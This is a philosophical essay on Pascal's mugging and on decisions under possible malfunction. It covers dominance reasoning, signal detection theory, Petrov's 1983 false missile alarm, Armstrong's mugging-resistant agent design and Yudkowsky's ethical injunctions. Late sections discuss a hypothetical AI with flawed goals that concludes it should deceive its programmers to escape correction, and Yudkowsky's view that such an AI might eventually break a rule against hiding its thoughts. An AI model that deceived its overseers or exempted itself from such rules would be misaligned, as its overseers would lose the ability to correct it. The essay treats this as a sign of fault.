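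In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek thinks people may ignore possibilities for being outlandish rather than for being improbable, though they don't have to. In one example, a shifty man offers to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic. In another, a warlord holds medicine that would save millions of children and promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek would gamble his pocket change on the snow but not on the magic, even if both gambles had the same expected value. Snow in Los Angeles is unlikely but fits what he believes about the world, whereas magic is possible only on theories he hardly believes.

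This comes closer to what bothers people about the mugger than a numerical threshold does. But it would also let physicists ignore any danger that depended on their best theories being wrong. Ord and colleagues showed that such dangers can make up most of the risk from a new experiment.

### Uncertainty about the rest of the world

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) proposes a much weaker rule than maximising expected utility: people should avoid any option that another option *stochastically dominates*, and may otherwise choose as they like. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach at least one level. At first this seems to allow almost anything. Suppose a gamble has an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. The gamble is more likely to save two lives than doing nothing is, but doing nothing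 is more likely to avoid a death. Neither dominates, so the rule allows either.

The rule becomes much stricter for people who care about the total value in the world, because they don't know how much value there is apart from their own choice. For any target total, winning the gamble reaches the target if the rest of the world is up to two lives short of it, while losing the gamble misses the target if the rest of the world is less than one life above it. When people are very uncertain about the rest of the world, the first situation is about twice as likely as the second. The gamble then improves the chance of reaching any given target, so it dominates doing nothing.

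The effect is weaker for long shots. Tarsney supposes that someone is 95 per cent sure that the value of the rest of the world lies within a range of 1,000 lives. They can take a gamble that has an even chance of costing one life and some chance of saving two. Expected value favours the gamble if the chance of saving two is above 25 per cent, and dominance requires it above about 25.2 per cent. If the gamble could save 2,000 lives instead, expected value favours it above 0.025 per cent, but dominance requires it only above about 0.3 per cent.

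Suppose a person can either save one life for certain or take a tiny chance of saving an astronomical number. Saving the one life affects whether the world reaches a target only if everything else leaves it less than one life short. If the uncertainty about everything else spans about a billion lives' worth of value, the chance of this is around one in a billion for targets near the middle of the range. The long shot can't raise the chance of reaching any target by more than its own probability of success. If that probability is well below one in a billion, saving the one life gives a better chance of reaching some targets, and the person may choose it however many lives the long shot could save.

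Under Tarsney's rule, Bostrom's Pascal may keep his wallet if he cares only about his own happy days. His uncertainty about how many he will have might be about 10,000 days, which would put the threshold for giving up one day at about 1 in 10,000. His estimate of 1 in 10 quadrillion is far below that.

But the rule gives much less protection to people who care about everyone. A one in a million chance that the angel is real is a thousand times above the one in a billion threshold, so a large enough promise would make the sacrifice compulsory. The threshold is also lower when the certain loss is smaller. If five dollars is worth a thousandth of a life, the threshold for giving it up is about one in a trillion. Tarsney thinks people should be far more uncertain than his figure of a billion lives implies, because nobody knows how large the universe is. That would lower the threshold further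 and make more improbable gambles compulsory. He accepts this because he finds the case for avoiding dominated options stronger than any intuition about strange gambles.

### Do opposite possibilities cancel?

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, keep expected utility theory but deny that it favours paying the mugger. Their answer resembles a standard objection to Pascal's wager, that another god might reward people who bet against the first one. A second visitor from the Seventh Dimension might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days for keeping his wallet. If this is as probable as the mugger keeping his promise, the two possibilities cancel out. Pascal overlooked the second one only because the mugger had drawn his attention to the first.

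Yudkowsky had rejected this kind of answer in *Pascal's Mugging*. Infinite rewards might cancel because they are all the same size, but large finite ones cancel only if their probabilities match almost perfectly. Suppose that paying and refusing each have about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of saving 10³⁰ lives, and that the chance is one part in a million higher for paying. The probabilities differ by only 10⁻²⁶, but with 10³⁰ lives at stake, paying saves 10,000 more lives in expectation. The mugger has said he will reward payment, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if his words made no difference to the probabilities.

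Hiller and Hasan reply that the mugger's request may count against him, since a being who could grant quadrillions of happy days would hardly need Pascal's wallet. This is a good reason to distrust him, but it does not make paying and refusing equally likely to bring an enormous reward. If paying is even slightly less likely to bring one, the difference favours refusing so strongly that Pascal might have to give up his house to avoid paying five dollars. Hiller and Hasan think that he has no reason to favour either side. They concede that he should perhaps accept the offer if he did have a reason to favour paying, which a burning sky might give him.

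Their answer does avoid the problem of dividing risks. Suppose the mugger might knock Pascal out in the next minute. If we divide that minute into quadrillionths of a second, an attack in any one of them is extremely improbable. But stepping away makes an attack less likely in each of them, and no opposite danger cancels this out, so Pascal should step back.

### Unreliable reasoning or dislike of long shots?

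Some of these answers are about whether to trust the mugger's story, and others are about whether to gamble on anything so unlikely. To tell them apart, imagine a gamble with known odds. A charity that everyone trusts has a fair machine that draws one number out of 10²¹. If a chosen number comes up, the charity will save 10³⁰ lives, but playing means losing one life. The expected number of lives saved is a billion.

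The leverage penalty gives no reason to refuse, because it lowers the prior probability of being in such a position, and here the evidence already shows that the player is in one. The possibilities of magic or of an opposite reward give no reason either, since nothing about the machine is outlandish and playing does make the prize more likely. Someone who still refuses must have some other reason, such as a limit on how much lives can matter, Sotala's threshold or Tarsney's permission to decline. These all concern values or attitudes to risk, and would apply even to a person who never made mistakes. Someone might ignore any probability below some number for a reason of this kind, or because people estimate such numbers badly, but the second reason does not apply to the machine.

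Beckstead and Thomas suspect that people confuse the two kinds of reason. Someone who hears of a tiny chance of an enormous benefit naturally wonders whether they are hallucinating or being tricked, and this may make recklessness seem worse than it would if the odds were known. In *Saving Fanaticism*, Kowalczyk likewise suggests that people may often be right to hesitate over such gambles even if fanaticism is true.

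A person can therefore refuse the mugger because the story is suspect, without deciding whether they would play the charity's machine. But they should be ready to change their mind if good checks support the story. Someone who refuses because the chance is so small can keep refusing until it is no longer small. Disliking long shots also gives someone who sees an angel little reason to refuse it, because a one in a million chance is no smaller than many risks that people sensibly guard against, including a crash on a short drive. To refuse the angel whatever it promises, they need a limit on how much the promise can matter, a prior that falls as the promise grows, or a reason like Kant's that does not depend on the odds.

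## Should a policy be built for malfunction or for the unlikely case?

Many people could have the experience of seeing an angel, and most of them would be hallucinating or falling for a trick. The decision about what to do can still seem unique, since each person may have the experience only once. One way to take everyone into account is to choose a *policy*, a rule fixed in advance for how to respond to each kind of evidence one might receive. Such a policy will either harm the people who are mistaken or fail the rare person who sees a real angel.

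### Comparing two policies

The simplest choice is between always acting on a certain kind of evidence and never acting on it. As before, p is the prior probability of the hypothesis and e is the probability that the hypothesis is false and some error or deception produces the evidence anyway. Let s be the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, B the gain from acting when it is true, and L the loss from acting when it is false. Compared with never acting, a policy of acting brings the gain B with probability p × s and the loss L with probability e. It is therefore better only if

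p × s × B > e × L

Suppose p is 10⁻¹², e is 10⁻⁶ and s is 1. Acting is then the better policy only if B is more than a million times L. If a trillion people followed this policy, one would gain B and a million would lose L.

Someone who calculates expected utility after seeing the angel will get the same answer, because they only divide both sides of the comparison by the probability of seeing it. But comparing the policies in advance makes it easier to remember the million people who suffer from the mistake.

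Suppose an angel's promise to save lives has a one-in-a-million chance of being true, and five dollars is worth a thousandth of a life. If the angel asks for five dollars, it must promise to save more than 1,000 lives to make paying worthwhile. If it asks for a killing, it must promise to save more than a million. The same vision can therefore justify a small payment without coming close to justifying a death. A large enough promise could still justify killing, unless the prior probability falls as the promise grows or, as Kant held in Abraham's case, killing is wrong while any doubt remains.

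### The threshold in signal detection theory

Psychologists and engineers have studied the same trade-off for decades in *signal detection theory*, which grew out of work on radar. The theory covers any task in which someone has to decide from unclear evidence whether something is present. They can be right by detecting it (a hit) or by correctly reporting that it is absent, and wrong by missing it or raising a false alarm.

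Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of two people who study a set of faces and then try to pick them out from a larger set. One recognises 84 per cent of the old faces and wrongly claims to recognise 16 per cent of the new ones. The other recognises 98 per cent of the old faces but also claims to recognise half of the new ones. According to the theory, their memories are equally good, even though the first person gets 84 per cent of answers right and the second only 74. The difference is that the second person says "old" on weaker evidence. In the theory, the amount of evidence a person requires is their *criterion*.

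The best criterion follows from the inequality above. Dividing both sides by p × e × B gives

s / e > L / (p × B)

When p is tiny, s/e is almost equal to the likelihood ratio, so this threshold is how strong the evidence must be before a person should act. In the smoke-alarm example, the prior probability of a fire was 1 in 10,000 and the potential gain from getting up was about 10,000 times the lost sleep. The threshold is therefore about 1, and the alarm's likelihood ratio of 100 is well above it. If an angel offers a benefit 1,000 times as large as the loss, and the prior is one in a trillion, the threshold is a billion. But if the false-report probability is one in a million, no vision can have a ratio above a million. No vision can then meet the threshold, so the best policy amounts to never acting.

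A criterion that produces more mistakes can be the better one if those mistakes do less harm. In *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, Lynn and Barrett (2014) simulate someone who has to judge from scowls whether people are angry, when half of them are. Each correct answer earns 10 points, missing an angry person loses 1 point and a false alarm loses 15. The most accurate criterion gives 84 per cent correct answers and an average of 7.1 points per judgement. A stricter one lowers accuracy to 82 per cent but raises the average to 7.5 points, because more of the mistakes are misses rather than false alarms.

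The mathematics cannot determine how bad each kind of mistake is. CREATE (2022), a research centre that has applied the theory to aviation security, calls the acceptable trade-off between the two errors an inherently subjective value judgment. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) note in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* that researchers have usually studied unclear evidence and uncertain payoffs separately, although many real decisions involve both. A doctor considering a biopsy must interpret a blurred image and predict what the biopsy will do for the patient. Someone who sees an angel must likewise judge whether it is real and whether the bargain is worth the risk.

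### The Soviet missile warning of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. A siren sounded, and a screen warned of a US missile launch. According to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), for which he gave an interview, the computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". It then reported four more missiles. Petrov's job was to pass such warnings to the Soviet leadership, but he told army headquarters that the system had malfunctioned. When nothing had happened after twenty-three minutes, he knew he was right.

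*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) says the satellite probably detected sunlight reflected off high clouds above a missile base in Montana. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) reports that the software could not properly handle such reflections.

Petrov doubted the alert for several reasons. He expected an American attack to be massive, and thought nobody would start a war with five missiles. Radar operators told him they could see nothing. He was also suspicious because the alert was so clear: it had passed 28 or 29 separate checks, and he was not sure this was possible in the circumstances. If all of those checks used data from the same satellite, one patch of sunlight could have caused a false result in every one.

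The number of reported missiles and the lack of confirmation from radar are matters of record, but nobody knows the probabilities. The best figures on false alarms come from the United States. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses records from 1977 to 1983, when between 43 and 255 warnings a year led American officers to hold a first-level conference about a possible attack. They held about 1,000 of these conferences in seven years, all over false alarms, and six warnings reached the next level. These figures do not give the false alarm rate for a new Soviet satellite system.

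The following numbers are therefore only illustrative. Suppose the chance of an American attack that year was 1 per cent, or about 1 in 36,500 on any one night, and the satellites produced a false alarm like this once in 1,000 nights. Even if every real attack would have looked like this, a false alarm was about 37 times more probable than an attack. If only 1 in 100 real attacks would have begun with five missiles and nothing on radar, s is 0.01 and a false alarm was about 3,650 times more probable. Reporting an attack would then have been better only if B was more than 3,650 times L.

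B is unlikely to have been that large. A prompt report of a real attack might have let the Soviet Union fire its missiles before losing them, but it would not have saved the people the American missiles were about to hit. A mistaken launch would have started a nuclear war. Petrov later put the odds that the attack was real at 50-50. Even at those odds, he was right not to report an attack if starting a war by mistake would have been worse than failing to answer a real one.

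The effect a report would have had is also uncertain. The BBC says retaliation would have been almost certain in the political climate of 1983. But Podvig says Soviet commanders never relied on the system to detect isolated launches, only a massive attack. Forden and colleagues add that the computer may have sent the warnings to the General Staff automatically.

This uncertainty affects the comparison less than one might expect, because a report could do good or harm mainly by leading to a launch. If commanders would have launched after 1 in 100 such reports, whether or not the attack was real, B and L were both 100 times smaller than if every report led to a launch, and their ratio was the same. But if commanders would have checked the radar first, a false report was less likely than a true one to lead to a launch. Such a check would have made reporting safer, and the possibility of one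 weakens the popular claim that Petrov alone prevented a war.

### Acts that someone can undo

L is much smaller if someone can undo the act once they discover the mistake. A woman who hears a voice warning of an earthquake can take her children to sleep at her sister's house. If the voice was a hallucination, she has lost one comfortable night. If she sells her own house instead, she may never be able to buy it back.

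But an act is reversible in practice only if somebody will notice the mistake and want to correct it. A man who gives his savings to a prophet may have a legal right to ask for them back, but he will not ask while the delusion lasts. He would be safer leaving the money with a friend who can refuse to hand it over.

Doing nothing can be irreversible too. If the earthquake is real, the woman cannot go back and move her children out of the house. B already includes this loss, so the irreversibility of one option is not enough to decide between them. Considering reversibility is still useful because it can lead to acts that keep most of B while greatly reducing L. For example, a night at the sister's house would protect the children from the earthquake as well as selling the house would.

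### Waiting for more evidence

Suppose the person who sees an angel can make an independent check before acting, and the check has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly confirming the angel. If they act only when the check confirms the angel, e falls from one in a million to one in a billion. A second independent check would reduce it to one in a trillion. The table shows how many lives the angel must save to make acting worthwhile, assuming a real angel would always pass the checks.

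| What the angel asks for | No checks | One check | Two checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five dollars | More than 1,000 | More than 1 | Any at all |
| Killing one person | More than 1 million | More than 1,000 | More than 1 |

Waiting can mean losing the chance to help. In this example, making one check is still better than acting at once unless the delay would lose a benefit worth nearly a million times L. So when evidence is this weak, someone who has time to check should almost always do so. A demand for an immediate answer should also make people suspicious, since a con artist has a strong reason to prevent checks. But some real emergencies leave no time to check either, so urgency does not prove that an offer is false.

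Missile warnings show both the benefits and the drawbacks of waiting. In 1979, American missile crews received a warning of a massive Soviet strike because someone had mistakenly loaded a training tape into a computer. Forden and colleagues recount that leaders checked the raw satellite data and saw no launches. In 1995, Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket that looked like an American submarine missile. Forden and colleagues think Russia's satellites helped settle the matter by showing no launches from American missile fields. In Petrov's case, radar correctly contradicted the satellites.

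Petrov could not wait indefinitely for ground radar to confirm the satellite warning. Forden and colleagues say that radar alone might give Soviet leaders 15 minutes to decide, while satellites might extend this to 30. Waiting for confirmation would have used up half that time.

Barrett and colleagues describe two nuclear launch policies that make this trade-off differently. Under "launch on warning", leaders may fire if either satellites or radar indicate an attack, while "launch under attack" requires both. Requiring both reduces false alarms but leaves less time to respond. Barrett and colleagues assume that the United States and Russia use the stricter standard in calm periods and the looser one in a crisis, though experts disagree about what the two countries do.

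A looser standard makes some sense in a crisis because an attack is more probable, but leaders are also more likely to believe a false alarm. In the model, the two countries are in crisis less than 0.2 per cent of the time on average, yet crises account for about half of the estimated risk of a mistaken war.

More time would help, because more false alarms would come to light before anyone had to decide. Submarine missiles fired from close to a country's coast leave its leaders little or no warning. If both countries kept their submarines far away, and each could be confident that the other was doing so, the model's median estimate of the risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year. These figures are very uncertain, with a 90 per cent range of 0.02 to 7 per cent for the present risk.

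Anthony Barrett points out in *False Alarms, True Dangers* that requiring independent sensors (satellites and radar) to agree would not prevent errors that arise elsewhere. In 1980, for example, a faulty computer chip caused the American warning system to report incoming missiles.

### Useless and harmful mistakes

Two errors that produce the same experience can have very different consequences. Suppose a voice tells a man to push a stranger off a railway platform to save a city. Pushing the stranger harms nobody if the man is dreaming, but it kills someone if he is awake and hallucinating the voice.

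The total expected loss is therefore the sum of each possible error's probability multiplied by its loss. If nine out of ten false reports of this kind come from dreams and the rest from waking hallucinations, the average loss is a tenth of a life. With the same p and e as before, the voice would have to save more than 100,000 people rather than a million. As with Boltzmann brains, cases in which the choice has no effect add nothing to either side of the comparison, however common they are.

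A man on a railway platform who suspects he is dreaming should not assume that killing a stranger there would be harmless. He needs to know how often people with his experience are awake, since a mental malfunction may make a real platform feel like a dream. If he is unsure, he should act as if the stranger is real, because he loses little by walking away in a dream and saves a life if he is awake.

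Some acts are useless but safe under every likely malfunction. A person who thinks they have received a message about a gas leak can open a window. If the message was imaginary, the room gets a little cold. A policy of acting on even very poor evidence can be sensible when, as here, the loss L is tiny for every error.

### When deceivers learn the policy

Deciding to act on hallucinations does not usually make them more common, but con artists seek out people who will pay them. A policy that looks worthwhile at the present rate of deception may therefore fail once others learn about it.

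Suppose p is 10⁻¹², e is 10⁻⁶ and B is two million times L. By the inequality, a policy of paying has expected gains twice its expected losses. But if news of the policy spreads and attracts ten times as many tricksters, e rises to about 10⁻⁵, and the expected losses become five times the gains. Raising the required reward does not solve the problem, because tricksters can simply promise more. They have to spend more only if the policy requires something hard to fake, such as passing a check the payer chooses without telling them.

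Limiting the payment also helps. Someone who will give a mysterious stranger five dollars once in their life can lose only that much, and attracts few tricksters because the gain is so small. If they were willing to hand over a house, a trickster would have reason to spend weeks preparing.

The same danger exists in nuclear warning systems. In *False Alarms, True Dangers*, Barrett warns that terrorists or other adversaries might try to exploit these systems, for instance by launching a rocket that looks like an American or Russian one, or by attacking their computers. If a country is known to launch on one kind of evidence, anyone who wants a war has a reason to fake that evidence.

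But a policy that others know about can also do good by changing how they behave. Barrett notes that some Russian analysts favour launching on warning because it preserves deterrence. If an enemy knows it cannot destroy the missiles on the ground, it has less reason to attack, so p falls. The inequality leaves out this benefit because it covers only what happens after a warning. Someone choosing a policy should compare the values of p and e they expect under each policy, rather than use today's values for every policy.

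### Armstrong's agent

In *Anti-Pascaline agent*, the researcher Stuart Armstrong proposes a design for an artificial agent that would resist Pascal's mugging. The agent chooses once among complete policies instead of judging each offer separately. Each policy specifies what the agent would do in response to anything it might observe.

The agent compares policies using a small probability, ε. For each policy, it finds a utility level so high that the policy has at most an ε chance of reaching or exceeding it, and counts any better result as only that good. It sets a lower limit in the same way and counts any worse result as only that bad. It then picks the policy with the highest expected utility after these adjustments.

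Armstrong illustrates the design with nearly free lottery tickets. Suppose ε is 1 in 1,000 and nothing else affects the agent's utility. If the agent will be offered only one ticket, with a 0.75 in 1,000 chance of winning, it does not buy it, however large the prize. If it will be offered two such tickets, it buys both, because together they give about a 1.5 in 1,000 chance of winning something. If it has only an even chance of being offered a single ticket with a 1.5 in 1,000 chance of winning, it decides in advance not to buy, because its overall chance of winning is again 0.75 in 1,000.

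Choosing whole policies helps with repeated risks. A commenter on the post objects that a self-driving car that ignores any risk below 1 in 10,000 would keep overtaking into oncoming traffic until it crashed. Armstrong's agent would drive more carefully because it would consider the whole series of manoeuvres together. But the objection applies to a car that uses the threshold separately for each manoeuvre, and Armstrong shows that no simple adjustment fixes this. An agent that builds short-sighted assistants may need to give them a higher threshold than its own, a lower one or the same one, depending on which offers it expects.

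The agent caps B in the two-policy inequality. Suppose ε is one in a billion and that, leaving angels aside, the agent has a one in a billion chance of doing good worth about 1,000 lives more than usual. It will then treat a real angel's promise as worth about 1,000 lives, whether the angel offers to save ten thousand people or ten billion. With p at 10⁻¹² and e at 10⁻⁶, the agent might be barely willing to pay five dollars, but it would never kill.

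The drawback of this policy is that the agent may refuse to act in a real emergency. Suppose a real angel can save ten billion people if one person is sacrificed, and that checks have reduced e to 10⁻⁸. The probability that the angel is real is now about 1 in 10,000, so the sacrifice would save a million lives in expectation. The agent counts this as only a tenth of a life and refuses. It would not agree until further checks had raised the probability to about 1 in 1,000, and by then it might be too late. If nothing else in its life could ever be very good or bad, even conclusive evidence would not make it care, because it chose its policy when the chance of meeting a real angel was one in a trillion.

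A higher ε would make the agent harder to exploit, but people routinely guard against one-in-a-million risks, as *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* points out, so a threshold above that level would exclude many ordinary precautions. A high ε would also limit how much weight the agent gives to disasters it might cause by mistake. Armstrong says the limits on good and bad results need not use the same ε. Someone worried about malfunction could choose a much smaller one for bad results, so that the agent still took rare disasters seriously.

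The main objection in the comments is that the design misrepresents what people want. Suppose an outcome is worth 4/ε and the agent can give up 1 unit of value for an ε/2 chance of it. The agent refuses, even though the expected return is 2. The commenter argues that anyone who valued the outcome that much would be horrified to lose it merely because it was improbable. So a person who likes the agent's answer must either value the outcome less than they say or distrust the agent's probabilities.

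Armstrong replies that some people believe in unlimited value but still want to refuse muggers, partly because being known as an easy target could do immense damage, and that people's values are solid for everyday events but much more tentative for extreme ones. This is a reasonable defence of having some limit while people are unsure of their values, but it works less well as a response to malfunction. Someone who distrusts the evidence can raise e, then lower it again if better checks justify doing so, whereas Armstrong's limit on B stays the same however good the checks are.

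## Should the answer be fixed in advance as a rule?

Every policy compared so far depends on estimates. Someone deciding whether to obey an angel has to judge how often people hallucinate angels and how much harm a mistake would do, and any fault that made them hallucinate the angel may also distort those judgments. One response is to settle the answer for certain acts beforehand, for example by resolving never to kill an innocent human being, however good the reasons seem at the time.

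Yudkowsky defended rules of this kind in two blog posts. His example in *Ethical Injunctions* (Yudkowsky, 2008) is a rule never to murder an innocent person who has helped you, "even if it's the right thing to do". The wording is deliberately paradoxical. He means that someone who concludes that such a murder is right is far more likely to have made a mistake than to have found a real exception, and so should refuse even though refusing will seem wrong at the time.

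Yudkowsky calls such a rule an *ethical injunction*. His earlier *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) defined it as a rule without exceptions, justified because people would break it mistakenly more often than correctly.

### When a conclusion is evidence of a fault

Yudkowsky introduces the idea with an artificial intelligence that can rewrite its own code but whose goals are still unfinished. A programming error might make it want to fill the universe with tiny smiley faces. The AI would then have a reason to deceive its programmers, who would otherwise correct the error. So if the AI concludes that it should deceive them, the most likely explanation is that its goals contain an error.

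Yudkowsky would want the AI to shut down automatically at that point, without first considering whether it should, because an AI with the wrong goals would probably decide against it. An AI that knew it was unfinished could accept this rule while its goals were still sound. He admits that he had not worked out the mathematics, and says that his real topic is human ethics.

He gives two reasons why humans need such rules. The first, which he develops in *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* (Yudkowsky, 2008), is that evolution has biased human judgment. He calls this running on "corrupted hardware". Revolutionaries may sincerely believe that they are seizing power for everyone's benefit and then use it for their own, because ancestors who behaved this way had more descendants. If so, a person's belief that their power grab would help others is poor evidence that it would.

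The second reason is that some acts usually turn out well but occasionally cause a disaster the person had not thought of. His main example is self-deception. A comforting false belief may make someone happier for years, but then lead them to pray about a lump instead of seeing a doctor.

Yudkowsky thinks different minds can need different rules. If the only way to save five people were to push one person in front of a train, he thinks a well-designed AI with accurate estimates could be right to push, but a human should distrust any situation that seems to call for it. If a philosopher stipulates that the push is certain to work, Yudkowsky suggests replying that no human could be that certain. But he admits that this reply feels like a dodge, since every human legal system has to accept some risk of jailing innocent people in order to jail guilty ones.

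Yudkowsky thinks the tendency to be corrupted by power is a biological adaptation that would not appear by itself in such an AI. Phil Goetz objected in the comments that Yudkowsky was blaming human fallibility for everything and ignoring how unpredictable consequences are for any mind. Another reader asked what an AI should do if it had good reason to think its hardware was hostile. Both points seem right, and the unfinished AI in Yudkowsky's other post supports them, since its fault has nothing to do with evolution. Any reasoner that may have a fault it cannot detect has some reason to adopt such rules.

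Unlike Kant, Yudkowsky judges the rule against killing by its results and would drop it for beings who could reliably tell when killing would do more good than harm.

### Putting the chance of error into the calculation

If the case for the rule rests on probabilities, it seems that a person could include them in the calculation and choose the action with the highest expected utility. Two commenters argued about this under *In conclusion* (Armstrong, 2009), a post about expected utility in extreme cases. When the discussion turned to ways for a charity to raise a great deal of money, a commenter called wedrifid remarked that fraud had the right pattern of payoffs, and cited *Ethical Injunctions* as the reason not to commit it. Wedrifid recommended multiplying the probabilities by the values and then doing a "sanity check" on the result.

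Another commenter, Pavitra, objected to making the check a separate step. Pavitra thought people should estimate the probability that they are sane and use it to compare all their options, including asking a friend whether they are crazy. Wedrifid replied that anyone who could do this reliably would not need injunctions. Pavitra compared this to saying that someone who could build a house reliably would not need protection from the weather. Pavitra's point was that a calculation that properly includes the chance of error already provides the protection people want from a rule.

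An example with invented numbers helps show what each of them got right. Suppose 1,000 people each come across an apparent reason to kill one person in order to save a hundred. One person's reason is genuine, and that person believes it. The other 999 have reasons that come from delusions, tricks or bad arguments, and a fifth of these people believe their reasons. About 201 people therefore believe they should kill, and one of them is right.

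If these people knew the figures, each would put the probability of being right at 1 in 201. Killing would then save an expected 100/201 of a life, or about half a life, but take a whole one. They would all refuse, as they would under a rule against killing, so Pavitra is right that an accurate calculation can replace the rule.

But suppose they all think that only 5 per cent of people would believe a false reason. Each would then expect about 50 mistaken believers for every correct one, and would calculate that killing saves about two lives for each one it takes. All 201 would kill, and 200 people would die for nothing. They reach the right answer only if they estimate the figure at about 10 per cent or more. A deluded person is especially likely to estimate it too low, because the delusion can affect this estimate too. This is a strong practical argument for wedrifid's side. As a reader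 of *Ethical Injunctions* pointed out, everyone who ever carried out a terrible plan for the greater good had a calculation that supported it.

Yudkowsky makes a similar reply when he considers the objection himself. Thinking about one's own thinking can go wrong too, and he would not want an AI that had just decided to turn the Earth into paperclips to judge whether the warnings still applied. He also notices that people who believe they are cleverer than their ethics always want to relax the rules, never to tighten them. If they had only found errors in the rules, some of their corrections should make the rules stricter. This is only his impression of the people he had met, but anyone can check their own arguments for the same pattern.

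A rule can come from an earlier calculation. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky uses the example of leaving early for the airport. A traveller who decides in advance how much time to allow will usually do better than one who works out the minimum while tempted to spend five more minutes on email. So the dispute is largely about when to calculate. Someone who works out the answer while well rested and talking to friends is more likely to get it right than someone who does so while facing an angel.

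The two methods still differ when the stakes can grow without limit. In the example, even people who know the correct figures will kill if the promise rises from a hundred lives to a thousand, because the expected number saved is then about five. In his next post, *Prices or Bindings?*, Yudkowsky asks whether an ethical rule is a large penalty attached to an act or a binding that holds whatever the stakes. A mugger could outweigh any fixed penalty by promising more, but not a binding.

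One reader asked Yudkowsky what happens to his argument when 3^^^^3 lives are at stake. He replied that it then becomes even more important not to trust a plan that only seems like it will work. This is true if a bad plan could lead to those deaths. But someone who wrongly pays the mugger loses five dollars whether the mugger promised to save ten people or 3^^^^3, so the larger promise does not make that mistake worse.

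### The best plan to follow and the best plan to adopt

Schoenfield (2018), in *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence*, explains why the best plan to follow may not be the best plan to make. A holiday on the moon would be more exciting than a camping trip. But someone who plans a moon holiday will probably end up moping at home, while someone who plans a camping trip will probably go and enjoy it.

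She applies this to Aisha, the pilot who may be short of oxygen. One plan is to be as confident as the gauges and maps really justify, which is 99 per cent. A pilot who followed it perfectly would have an average Brier score of about 0.01, far better than the 0.25 she would get by dropping to 50 per cent. But half of the pilots who adopt this plan will calculate wrongly, which worsens the average for the whole group to about 0.49. Dropping to 50 per cent is therefore the better plan to adopt. A compromise of 70 per cent confidence would score 0.29, still worse than 0.25.

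Schoenfield proves that this holds for any measure of accuracy under which people always expect their own probabilities to score best, not just the Brier score. If a pilot expects to reach the right answer with probability r, the best plan to adopt is to have confidence r in whatever answer she reaches. This differs from a principle in Schoenfield's earlier work, quoted in *Best Laid Plans*, that a rational person chooses the plan that would make someone who followed it most accurate.

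Her argument is about belief, but the same distinction applies to actions. In the example of the 1,000 people, each person could plan to kill only when the reason is genuine, or plan never to kill. Some people who adopt the second plan will break it, so suppose that 2 per cent do, whether or not their reason is genuine. The table shows how each plan changes the number of people alive, compared with a world in which nobody kills.

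| Plan | If everyone follows it perfectly | If people adopt it and make mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Kill only for a genuine reason | 99 more | About 101 fewer |
| Never kill | No difference | About 18 fewer |

The first plan is better to follow, but the second is better to adopt. If fewer than about 12 per cent of people believed the false reasons, the first would also be better to adopt. The best plan to adopt is therefore the one that does best after allowing for the mistakes people will make in carrying it out, which is not always a strict rule.

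### When the exception is real

In the example, a hundred people die because the one person with a genuine reason to break the rule follows it. Yudkowsky accepts that rules can do this kind of harm. He compares breaking one to buying a lottery ticket, which may win even though the buyer had no good reason to expect it to.

Yudkowsky also describes a case that troubles him. During the Second World War, the Norwegian saboteur Knut Haukelid and his companions boarded a ferry to destroy a shipment of heavy water, which Germany needed for its nuclear programme. A watchman found them and agreed to overlook their presence when Haukelid said they were escaping the Gestapo. Haukelid considered warning him but decided this might endanger the mission. The ferry sank, and eighteen people died. Yudkowsky thinks Germany very probably would not have built a bomb anyway, but he cannot bring himself to criticise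 the decision. He ends the post unsure whether any injunction should hold in every possible state of mind.

A narrower rule against killing because of a private revelation might handle this case better. It would still stop Abraham, but it would not have applied to Haukelid, who did not rely on a vision or on an argument that only he had heard. Other people shared in the plan, and the war and the ferry's cargo were matters of public fact.

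Another reader said that he would have bombed Hitler's car in 1942 even if babies had surrounded it. He said selfish bias could not explain this, because the SS would probably have tortured him to death. That is a fair answer to Yudkowsky's first reason for injunctions, but not to the second, because the bomb might not have had the effect he expected. As someone else replied, he was assuming that Hitler's death would have stopped the war or the murder of the Jews.

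### When the fault affects the rule too

A plan to be cautious helps only people who can still carry it out. Schoenfield assumes that Aisha can still lower her confidence when she is short of oxygen, and sets aside impairments that would prevent this. The 2 per cent in the table is a similar assumption. If delusions made people break the rule as often as they made them believe false reasons, the rule would achieve nothing.

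A person may also keep the rule and misapply it. A man who has sworn never to harm an innocent person may come to believe that his neighbour is a demon. Abraham might tell himself that God will bring Isaac back to life, so the sacrifice is not really a killing. A rule is harder to misapply if it describes the act in terms that a delusion is unlikely to change. "Do not stab anyone" works better than "do not murder the innocent", because even a man who is wrong about who his neighbour is can usually tell that he is holding a knife. But the plainer rule also forbids stabbing an attacker in self-defence.

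Exceptions to a rule create the same difficulty. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky considers a rule that an AI must never hide its thoughts from its programmers. He thinks that an AI might one day be right to break the rule, once it is far more intelligent, but that if a young AI decides it has already reached that point, the decision is probably a symptom of failure. He compares such an AI to a human who feels too altruistic to be corrupted by power.

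He nevertheless thought that an AI could probably have a rule that lapsed once its intelligence was well above the human level because, unlike a human, it would not be tempted to overestimate itself to escape an inconvenient rule. This seems too optimistic, because an AI could still overestimate its intelligence through an ordinary error. A human who wants to allow exceptions would be safer letting someone else, such as a doctor or a trusted friend, decide when to make them.

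### Rules that cover too much

The economist Robin Hanson asked Yudkowsky which rules deserve this much protection. A society may want its members to believe they are never clever enough to question their leader, and many Christians have been told that God's plan is too subtle for them to judge. Another reader added that most religious people already respond to arguments against their faith with something much like Yudkowsky's automatic shutdown.

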